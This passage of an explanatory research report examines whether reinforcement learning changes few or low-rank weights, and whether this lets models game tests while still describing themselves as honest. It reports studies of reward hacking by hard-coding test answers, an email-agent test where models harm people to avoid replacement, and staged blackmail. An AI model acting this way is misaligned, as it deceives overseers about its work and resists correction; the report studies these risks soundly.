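# Sparse reinforcement-learning updates and the gap between what a model says of its character and how it acts

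## What is the difference between knowing a character and acting on it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to have a character, meaning a stable set of values and rules that the developer usually sets out in a document. The same models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards results, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. The two can conflict. If the tests are faulty, cheating may earn more reward than honest work, even though the document forbids it. After such training, a model might still be able to describe its character but no longer act on it. Some researchers have also reported that RL changes only a small share of the numbers that make up a model. Together, these points suggest the hypothesis that RL changes how a model behaves but not how it describes its character.

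### Weights, policies and two ways to train

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. To write a response, the system draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights get their first useful values in pre-training, when the model learns to continue books, news articles, code and forum threads. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls a model at this stage a base model. Post-training is everything a developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant.

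A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs in each context. Suppose that, on programming tasks with a faulty test, a coding model games the test 2% of the time, for example by hard-coding the expected answer, and writes an honest program the rest of the time. Those probabilities are its policy on such tasks. Its answer to the question "do you game tests?" is also an output, produced by the same weights, but in a context where someone asks the model about itself rather than gives it a task. A gap between what the model says and what it does opens when training changes its outputs more in one kind of context than in the other.

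Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example texts supplied by the developer. An algorithm nudges the weights to make each token of the examples more probable. In on-policy RL, the model learns from its own attempts instead. It writes several, perhaps eight, at the same problem, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. When the grader is an automatic check, such as a set of tests, the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

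SFT can therefore teach a model to write a sentence it would never have written, while RL can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. In *RL creates split personas*, an essay without new experiments, Betley (2026) argues that a well-behaved model almost never writes "I am going to do something bad now", so RL has nothing of that kind to strengthen. The model may sometimes write that the situation is only a simulation, and if that thought leads to a rewarded hack, RL will make it more common. In RL on coding tasks, the grader returns a score for each program, so no text about the model's character enters the training unless the model brings up its rules while reasoning.

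To state how far training has moved a policy, researchers use the KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In a context x, with π the old policy and π′ the new one, it is

KL(π′ ‖ π) = Σ π′(y | x) · log [ π′(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. The value is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy makes probable what the old one made rare. Suppose RL takes the invented model from gaming 2 faulty tests in 100 to gaming 60. Counting only whether it games the test or not, the divergence on those tasks is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.02) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.98), or about 1.7. If faulty tests turn up in one context out of a hundred and nothing else changes, the average over all contexts is about 0.017. So a policy can stay close to its starting point on average and still reverse itself in the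 one place where a rule applies.

### How developers teach a character

In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on post-training, Lambert defines character training as post-training that builds traits, values and manner into a model's weights, so that its persona is stable across conversations. He contrasts this with asking for a persona in the prompt, which works surprisingly well but is not stable. The document that sets out the character can take two forms. Anthropic's 2022 constitution listed principles for use in training, and the final behaviour was whatever that training produced. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the intended behaviour itself, so outsiders can compare the model with the text. Lambert thinks the two approaches are converging.

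Anthropic first made character training a separate stage for Claude 3 in 2024, using a fairly simple method. According to Amanda Askell, who worked on it, staff wrote down traits, and the model then generated user questions relevant to each trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they fit the trait. More recent methods combine three kinds of training.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is one way to teach a model about its character. A language model generates many texts that look like ordinary pre-training material and describe the character as if it were already a fact, and the developer trains on them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format matters by rewriting the same documents as questions and answers in a chat. Training on the original documents led to better recall of the constitution. They explain this by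 proposing that models learn facts about the world mainly from documents, and learn mainly how to use those facts from chats. A chat in which the assistant asserts unfamiliar things might also teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

The other two are demonstrations, or SFT on conversations in which the assistant follows the document, and RL in which a judge, usually another language model, scores answers against the document. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, put a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, through all three in that order. One of the five rules in their constitution was "Never Game an Evaluation". For the demonstrations, they had the model answer questions with the constitution in its instructions, kept the answers that complied, and trained the model on them without the constitution, so that the behaviour had to come from the weights.

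Documents can influence which value a model learns from demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on different documents. Both sets described the same preferences among cheeses, but the first explained them by a liking for affordable things and the second by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese, which were consistent with either value. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in fields such as art and fashion, and the second to endorse pro-American positions in politics.

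Li and colleagues also tried combining documents and demonstrations on a test in which a model, acting as a company's email agent, finds out that it may be replaced and has the chance to do harm to prevent it. The combination reduced Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%, while demonstrations that included reasoning, without the documents, left it at 48%. With enough demonstrations of that kind, Qwen3-32B did about as well without documents, so the documents are not strictly necessary. Still, in most of these runs, knowledge of the rules and practice in following them were separate, and a model could have one without much of the other.

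### Three things that "it knows its character" can mean

A model may be able to recite its rules or predict its own behaviour, or it may endorse the values when asked. People treat these as the same thing because they mostly occur together in a reasonably sincere person.

The invented coding model's documents include the rule "never game a test". After character training, it games 2 out of 100 faulty tests, and RL on badly made coding tasks then raises that to 60. An examiner then asks it three questions outside any coding task.

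When a model is asked what its rule about tests is, the right answer depends only on the document, so RL can make the answer wrong only by damaging the model's memory of that document. A model could forget the wording during long training on code and still have good habits, or it could remember the wording perfectly and game every test.

A model that says it would game "two or so" of 100 faulty tests is correct before RL but badly wrong afterwards, when it games about sixty. Only self-predictions can fail this way, because the model's behaviour changes while its forecast stays the same. The model can also keep its prediction accurate by raising it to about sixty, and its other answers need not change. It would then resemble a smoker who knows the health advice, agrees with it and correctly expects to smoke tomorrow.

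When someone asks a model whether gaming a test is wrong, there is no figure to compare its answer with. The model might state the rule, predict its own conduct correctly, and call the rule pointless. It might also condemn gaming with apparent conviction and do it anyway.

Experiments on real models show some of these gaps. Kutasov and colleagues say a key risk of SDF is that a model learns to recite its constitution without absorbing it. In their runs, models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often in a staged dilemma, which they take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the content. But the models also differed in how much document training they had received, which could have improved all three results. Two other findings, however, show that recitation and endorsement can differ even when no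 reward works against the character. Models, including the finished Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". And RL improved recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended scores, which the team could not fully explain.

Self-prediction is the sense of knowing a character that researchers can check most directly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measure how often a model does something under various conditions, such as how often it abandons a correct exam answer in each subject when the user pushes back. They then ask the model to estimate those rates and compare its estimates with the measurements. Most of what the models say about themselves fits AI assistants in general rather than the specific model, and their descriptions tend to be flattering. If a model predicts its own behavior inaccurately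 after RL, it may therefore have done so before RL too.

A gap between knowing and doing can also occur without a character. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. They also estimated how much worse the chosen move was than the best move given the agent's own apparent beliefs and preferences. This shortfall dropped from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before acting. The estimates are rough, because the preferences come from a fitted model that predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after. But the three cases are enough to show that a model can have correct information and not act on it. If a model breaks a rule it can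 recite, attributing that gap to RL therefore requires showing that the gap was smaller before RL.

### Four combinations, and the one that the hypothesis predicts

Self-prediction can be accurate or not, and behaviour can follow the rule or break it. For the invented model that gives four possibilities.

| | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-description | Forecasts honest work and works honestly | Forecasts gaming and games the tests |
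| Inaccurate self-description | Forecasts gaming but works honestly | Forecasts honest work but games the tests |

Successful character training produces a model that predicts it will work honestly and then does. The hypothesis predicts that RL that rewards gaming tests will make this model game them, though it will still predict that it will work honestly and still recite and endorse the rule against gaming. A model that predicted its own gaming after this training, or that had lost the rule, would be evidence against the hypothesis. A model could in principle expect to cheat and not do so, for instance after training on documents about dishonest AIs, but the hypothesis doesn't predict this.

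A commenter on Betley's essay asserts that misaligned models generally predict that they will act aligned. That is the predicted combination, but the commenter gives no data. Real models also do not fit neatly into the table, because they break rules only some of the time and in some situations. A model may even recite its rule in the middle of a task and then argue that the rule does not apply, as Khursheed and colleagues report of their character-trained models. In that case the model can still describe the rule and uses it in its reasoning, but does not follow it.

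### The hypothesis as a chain

Spelled out, the hypothesis makes four claims:

1. RL changes few of a model's weights.
2. The weights that hold its self-descriptions are among those that RL spares.
3. The few weights that RL does change are enough to shift behaviour.
4. Description and behaviour therefore come apart.

Nobody appears to have made this whole chain of argument, which this report assembles from separate literatures. The people who defend the claims at one end have mostly not written about those at the other.

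*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, reports that RL updates 5% to 30% of the parameters. A related paper, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), attributes this mainly to training on text close to what the model would write anyway, and connects it with RL's tendency to preserve earlier capabilities better than SFT. Du and colleagues (2025) find that post-training leaves factual knowledge stored in the same places. None of these results concerns what a model can state about its own character. Extending them from preserved skills and facts to a preserved self-description requires assuming that a model stores its self-description in much the way it stores other facts.

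Betley reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. On his account, an environment that rewards hacking pushes a model both towards hacking in general and towards hacking in situations like that one. Training in other environments cancels the general push but leaves part of the situation-specific one. The model then gives sensible answers when asked about a situation, but acts on different premises when it has a task to complete there. This argument doesn't depend on sparse updates and would work just as well if RL changed every weight. Betley himself calls the picture far from proven.

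The chain of claims is weakest between the second and third. If changing a few weights is enough to turn a model from honest work to gaming tests, it is not obvious why the same change should leave its answers about gaming unchanged. The same network produces both, and the answers also depend on the changed weights, so a small update does not by itself guarantee that. For the hypothesis to hold, the weights RL changes must matter a great deal when the model is working on a task and very little when someone asks it about itself.

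## How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

The first claim in the chain is the easiest to check, because anyone who has a model's weights from before and after RL can count how many differ. Write θ⁰ for the list of n weights before training and θ¹ for the same list afterwards. The update sparsity is

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If training alters 1.6 billion of a model's 8 billion weights, the sparsity is 80%. The formula leaves open how large a difference must be before it counts, and much of the later disagreement comes from that.

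### The first counts

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (May 2025), Mukherjee and colleagues compared model weights between stages of training, using models whose developers had released several stages. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged across ten models and seven training algorithms. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

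Three of the seven algorithms (PPO, GRPO and PRIME) are on-policy RL, as defined in the previous section. The other four, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train on a fixed collection of responses marked as better or worse. Only four of the ten models had gone through on-policy RL, and their sparsity ranged from 68.5% to 86.0%.

The changed weights were spread through the whole network, with a similar share in every layer and almost every weight matrix. Only the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale signals inside the network, hardly changed. Since RL changes some weights in every layer, the hypothesis cannot claim that a model's self-description survives RL merely because it is stored in a layer that RL doesn't change.

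To see whether the changed weights were enough on their own, the team retrained the starting model on the same data with every other weight frozen. They did this for both DPO and PRIME. The retrained models scored slightly higher on average than the models from the first run, 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights matched. Much of that agreement was guaranteed, because the frozen weights were the ones the first run had left unchanged. If those made up about 80% of the model, then about 70% of the retrained weights reached the same value for DPO and about half did for PRIME, which is still a lot but less than "nearly identical" suggests.

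A later experiment avoids the problem of hindsight by choosing the weights before RL begins. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) ranked the weights of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by how strongly the model's outputs depend on each one, then let RL change only the top-ranked weights. Training 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of the gain in mathematics that full training did, and training 5% produced 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse. For mathematics, at least, this supports the third claim in the chain, that changing a few weights is enough to shift behaviour. It does not show that only those weights would work, and Zhang and colleagues say that the set need not be unique.

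Different runs also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee's team trained one model twice with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. In a harder test, two runs differed in seed, data and algorithm. Of the weights the first run changed, 59.1% also changed in the second, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Of the weights the second run changed, 33.2% also changed in the first, compared with 12.9% expected by chance.

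Something in the starting model therefore influences where changes appear, but separate runs don't necessarily make the same change there. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models trained from the same starting model in separate RL runs, and found that their updates pointed in almost unrelated directions in nearly every layer. Averaging the weights of two such models produced a model that was worse at mathematics than the original two were on average, whereas averaging two SFT models produced a better one.

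### Data close to the policy

RL can leave most weights unchanged even without a KL penalty, a term that many RL methods include to keep the new policy near the old one. When Mukherjee's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, the sparsity was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Prior SFT to adapt the model to the data isn't necessary either. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL straight from a base model, and 86.0% of its weights stayed unchanged.

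The kind of training text made a much larger difference. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the model learns to imitate them. This is SFT on text the model wrote itself, and it left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one model and 69.4% in another that went through several rounds. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in a model that had first learned from similar data by SFT, but only about 7% in models for which the DPO data was unfamiliar.

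So imitation can produce a sparse update and preference training can produce a dense one. Updates tend to be sparse when the training text is close to what the model would have written anyway, and this closeness predicts sparsity better than whether the method counts as RL. On-policy RL always produces sparse updates in these comparisons because it trains on the model's own text. Zhang and colleagues point to the same pattern in on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own responses and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token.

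The evidence for this explanation is not clear-cut. Several comparisons use models that other people trained and released, so the learning rate and length of training may have differed along with the data. The difference between the methods is also less consistent than the first counts suggested. When Wu and colleagues applied the same tolerance of 0.00001 to a newer set of models, they found that one SFT model had left 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while one RL model had left only 46.5% unchanged.

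If the explanation is right, it also applies to character training. Khursheed and colleagues used the model's own answers as demonstrations, so training on them could well give a sparse update. Training on synthetic documents written by another model would more likely give a dense one. A developer who teaches the character with documents and coding with RL may therefore be making a sparse change on top of a dense one, which is the situation the hypothesis is about.

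### What sixteen bits can hold

The counts so far all depend on how computers store weights. Most of these models use bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing grows with the size of the number. Between 1/64 (about 0.016) and 1/32 (about 0.031), neighbouring values are 1/8192 (about 0.00012) apart.

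Suppose a weight is stored as 0.02002 and RL raises it by 0.00004 in total, to 0.02006. When the developer saves the model, the weight rounds back to 0.02002, because the next value the format can hold, 0.02014, is further away. Anyone who compares the files will conclude that RL never changed the weight. If RL had raised it by 0.00007 in total, it would have rounded up to 0.02014, and the comparison would show a change of 0.00012.

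The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 adds an error of its own, which can only make updates look sparser than they are when both versions of a model are in bfloat16. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring storable values are at most 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move by one or more values in the stored file and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The weight passes more than a hundred storable values, but the tolerance hides the change. Above 0.002, the spacing is at least 0.000015, so the tolerance hides no changes.

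Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count a weight w as unchanged, relative to its later value ŵ, if

|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w|, |ŵ|)

Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight counts as unchanged under this test only if its stored bits are identical. On this measure, RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT after this correction, but it changed up to 64% of them, which contradicts the claim that RL changes at most 30% of a model.

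Two released models appear in both sets of measurements. In DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, 77.4% of weights were unchanged by the fixed tolerance and 53.8% by the stricter test. In DeepCoder, a coding model, 70.3% and 45.5% were unchanged. In each case, the tolerance missed changes in about a quarter of the weights. The appendix to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* already contained a sign of this. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from the record 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, trained with PPO. It barely changed in others, such as DeepSeek's mathematics model.

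Even with better counting, rounding can still erase small updates. To test how much of the sparsity this explains, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that updates previously too small to register would change the stored weights. Most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) as finding that sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits, although the model gets no better at its task.

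Zhu and colleagues think rounding explains only part of the sparsity. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small updates accumulate from step to step. If RL kept moving a weight in one direction, the total change would eventually be large enough to show up after rounding. Weights that look unchanged after hundreds of steps must therefore have received updates that were very small or that cancelled out. Rounding only makes this pattern look like a sharp line between changed and unchanged weights. A later section covers theories of why the updates are so small for some weights.

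The sparsity is partly an artefact of rounding, but it is real for a model that runs in bfloat16, because a change lost in rounding leaves the weight exactly as it was. RL does not need this sparsity to work, since with finer storage nearly every weight changes and the model learns about as much. A safer version of the first claim in the chain is therefore that RL moves many weights by too little to register. If the gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves depended on most weights staying exactly the same, the gap should shrink under 32-bit storage, which seems unlikely.

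### One step at a time

Most of the 2026 measurements come from engineers trying to reduce how much data large RL systems send between machines. These systems use one group of machines to write responses and another to train the model, and after each update the training group must send the new weights to the first. If few weights have changed, it can send only those.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tracked five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found that about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one training step to the next. Yet about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, the signal that determines which way training pushes a weight. This is evidence against the first interpretation of the sparsity, that most weights received no push.

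Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.000003, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. A change must exceed about 1/256 of the weight's size to be visible in bfloat16, so in a typical single step only weights smaller than about 0.0008 can visibly change, and most weights are larger than that. Learning rates above roughly 0.000005 made their training unstable, so most changes are invisible at the learning rates where RL works. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the visible share of the update also grows with the learning rate in SFT, so the effect is not limited to RL.

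*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of rounding most clearly, because it compares the same training steps in several number formats. In a GRPO run on a model with 30 billion weights, an average step changed 99.5% of the weights in the 32-bit master copy. The figure was 2.4% in a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than bfloat16, 0.6% in bfloat16 itself, and less than 0.1% in an 8-bit format. Results were similar across five RL set-ups, including one in which the model worked as an agent.

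The number of weights that change also depends on the training algorithm. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. After RL on mathematics, 91.3% of Qwen3-8B's weights were unchanged with AdamW and 99.99% with SGD. The two versions performed about equally well, averaging 55.6 and 55.8 on one set of tests. The researchers say the gap in sparsity arises partly because AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, while SGD leaves them small. Two runs can therefore reach about the same ability even though one visibly changes hundreds of times as many weights as the other. Update sparsity is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, and probably to how far its behaviour has moved.

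The per-step figures don't show how many weights change over a whole run. If each step changed a fresh random 0.6% of the weights, about 91% would have changed at least once after 400 steps. Real runs stay well below that because they often change the same weights again. In the run that Hu and colleagues followed, more than 70% of the positions that changed in the tenth step had already changed in an earlier one, in a typical part of the network. But 99% sparsity per step is compatible with a total sparsity of 90% or 40%, so finding the total requires comparing the first and last weights.

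### Long runs and large models

Few such comparisons exist for long training of very large models, the kind of RL that matters most here. Mukherjee's team saw sparsity in their PRIME run fall at first and then settle near 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86.0% sparsity after more than 8,000 steps, which they took as a sign that longer training would not change sparsity much.

Later evidence, however, suggests that more weights change as training continues. Zhu and colleagues found the lowest shares of unchanged weights, 38.4% and 36.3%, in two versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights that Nvidia had trained for more than 3,000 steps. In three other RL models with the same starting point, between 45.5% and 53.8% of weights were unchanged. The long runs also used more varied tasks, with logic puzzles and instruction-following alongside mathematics and code, so their length may not be the only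 reason for the difference. But Wu and colleagues followed two models through training with PPO and saw sparsity decline gradually in both. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of weights changed in each of 800 steps, but this doesn't rule out such a decline, because different weights may change at different steps.

Larger models seem to keep a greater share of their weights unchanged. Under the strictest tolerance, the same DPO recipe left 76.0% of the weights unchanged in a model with 8 billion weights and 87.6% in one with 70 billion. In the recount by Zhu and colleagues, the largest model, with 30 billion weights, also had the highest share, 91.7%. Hu and colleagues found that more than 99.5% of the weights in a 671-billion-weight model were unchanged per step, but they did not report a total for a whole run. The only model of that size with a published total is DeepSeek-R1-Zero,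 at 86.0%, which was measured with the fixed tolerance.

Frontier models are presumably both large and trained with long RL runs, and in published trends these two factors have opposite effects on how many weights change. The companies behind closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT do not release weights from before and after RL, so outsiders cannot count the changes.

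## Are the changes low-rank?

Sparsity and low rank are separate properties, but people often treat both as meaning "small" and conclude that because RL changes few weights, the change is also low-rank. Low rank would support the hypothesis more than sparsity does.

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix multiplies a list of numbers, x, that represents the text at that point in the network. Training adds an update, ΔW, to the matrix. The sparsity of ΔW is the share of its entries that are zero. Its rank is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none of them can be built by scaling and adding the others. Here are two updates to a 4-by-4 matrix:

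```
          A                            B
0.1   0     0     0          0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1
0     0.1   0     0          0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1
0     0     0.1   0          0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1
0     0     0     0.1        0.1   0.1   0.1   0.1
```

In update A, 12 of the 16 entries are zero, so its sparsity is 75%. Its rank is still 4, the maximum, because no row is a linear combination of the other three. Update B changes every weight, so its sparsity is zero, but its rank is 1 because its rows are identical.

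Training changes the matrix's output for x by ΔW·x. Under A, the output changes for every nonzero x. Under B, it stays the same whenever the four numbers in x add up to zero, as in (1, −1, 0, 0). A low-rank update can therefore preserve the output for many nonzero inputs, however many weights it changes, while a sparse update may change the output for all of them.

### Nearly full rank, by a strict count

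*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al.) also reports the rank of the update matrices in four models. The average rank in each model was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible, with little difference between the two models trained with on-policy RL and the two trained on responses labeled as better or worse. The sparse updates described in the previous section are therefore nearly full-rank.

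However, rank counts every direction equally, no matter how weak. Adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of B raises its rank from 1 to 4, although the update hardly changes. Rounding to bfloat16 scatters similarly small errors over a whole matrix, so a stored update could have nearly full rank even if RL had pushed the weights in a single direction. To find out whether a few directions dominate, researchers need to measure how strong each one is.

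### One direction among thousands

Singular value decomposition does this by splitting any matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the input pattern the term responds to, u is the pattern it adds to the output, and the singular value σ sets the strength. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. A term's share of the update's energy is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ². In update A, the four terms are equally strong, so each has 25% of the energy. In B with the altered diagonal, the singular values are 0.401, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, so the first term has more than 99.99% of the energy even though the rank is 4.

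Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the first term of each update matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the starting model. Across several model families and RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, models with these rank-1 updates averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on tasks that were mostly mathematical. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more terms.

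That percentage is a ratio of two accuracies, which makes the recovery look more complete than it is. Suppose a model went from 60% to 80% during RL. The model before RL would have 75% of the final accuracy, and a rank-1 version scoring 79.2% would have 99% of the final accuracy but 96% of the gain. Still, the result also held in Kuhn poker, a simplified card game. After training by self-play, a 4-billion-weight model won 65% of its games against a Gemini model, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

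The first term alone can recover most of the gain, but only when it is made much larger than it was in the RL update. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that RL updates have one large singular value followed by a long tail of smaller ones, which together hold most of the energy. Without rescaling, they say, the first term is too weak to have much effect. The scaling factor is one divided by the square root of the first term's share of the energy, so researchers would multiply a term holding 4% by five. When Cai and colleagues tried other strong terms one at a time, several also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first.

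Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, report another rank-1 result, but for a different matrix. They saved three Qwen models after each of 500 training steps, wrote out each update as one long row, and stacked the rows. If this stack has rank 1, the weights have moved along a straight line from where they started, but the updates themselves can have any rank. For example, if A has rank 4 and the total change to the weights is first A, then 2A, then 3A, the stack has rank 1 while every update has rank 4. So this finding is compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee's team measured.

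Wei and colleagues estimated the line from the first 15% to 20% of the steps and extended it to the end. On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL raised the three models from 48.2%, 64.0% and 73.9% to 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5%. The extrapolated versions scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, so each achieved at least 92% of RL's gain. But in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the first ten saved versions of each model to forecast the top component in the next five, and a straight line failed for more than half of the parameters.

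### What the other directions do

If one direction is enough for mathematics, the rest of the update could be noise, or it could have effects that mathematics tests don't measure. Ye and colleagues think it has such effects, and describe the weaker components as "responsible for safety, robustness, and subtle feature alignment". If they are right, RL changes skills along one direction and protects character along others, which would matter for the hypothesis.

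Ye and colleagues compared five RL-trained models with rank-1 versions of the same models. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, four of the rank-1 versions scored about 4 points lower than the originals. The same four also scored lower on general knowledge, and three of them on instruction-following. The fifth, a Llama model, rose from 45.2% to 66.1% on SafetyBench. Ye and colleagues attribute the rise to its training, which included SFT as well as RL.

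The scores of one Qwen model weaken the claim. It scored 78.3% on SafetyBench before RL, 77.4% after it, and 73.2% with only the enlarged first component of the update. If the weaker components had been adding safety, removing them should at worst have returned the model to its starting score, but it scored lower than that. It seems more likely that the enlarged component does some damage of its own, which the full update avoids because its first component is smaller. Testing a random update of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

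Ye and colleagues also argue that the tail cannot be noise because its singular values fall at a steady, almost linear rate. But the singular values of a large random square matrix do the same over most of their range, so the shape of the tail does not rule out noise. A training experiment gives better evidence of what the tail does. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its first component, then continued training. The model earned less reward on its training problems than one trained normally, but did almost as well on new problems. So the weaker components help a model earn reward, though much of that help applies only to the problems it trained on. The models trained this way also scored lower on SafetyBench, as the other rank-1 models had.

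### How small an update can be

The experiments so far shrink an update after training, but a stricter test limits the update's rank from the start. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters with full training in RL on mathematics. With the best learning rate for each, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B matched full training on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Low-rank adapters also performed about as well as full training in a larger run with Qwen3-8B. The *Tina* reasoning models, which have 1.5 billion weights and used LoRA during RL, were competitive with fully trained models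 built on the same base.

Schulman and his colleagues had expected this, because RL provides little information. In SFT, every token of an example provides information, whereas in RL an answer of thousands of tokens may be marked only right or wrong, which is at most one bit. Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million trainable numbers, which is more than enough.

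The same estimate shows that we can infer little about what a model learned from the number of weights that changed. It counts about 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, or 5.3 million bits at one bit per answer. RL visibly changed about 94 billion of the model's 671 billion weights (14%), so the rewards cannot have determined each change individually. Most of the detail must come from the starting weights, the text the model happened to write, and the way the training algorithm turns a few bits into an update to every weight.

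Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their adapter has the form

W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + … + c_kP_k)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the two strongest singular terms of the original matrix W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training sets only the coefficients c, which many matrices can share. With 13 trained coefficients in the whole model, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. SFT with the same adapter reached 83%. Averaged over six sets of mathematics tests, GSM8K among them, 196 coefficients achieved 87% of the improvement that full training did.

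Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Some of their results fit this. Before training, the model scored 76% in the GSM8K experiment but 88.2% in baseline results they took from another project, so part of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five coefficients and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training.

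Before rounding, these adapters change nearly every weight in the matrices they apply to, as B does. Full training produces an update more like A, one that leaves many weights unchanged but has nearly full rank. Both methods reach similar scores in mathematics, so RL can improve a model's reasoning without a sparse or high-rank update.

### Same places, different directions

Separate RL runs don't seem to find the same few directions, even if so little information is enough for each run. As mentioned in the previous section, Wu and colleagues found almost unrelated updates in two pairs of mathematics models. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

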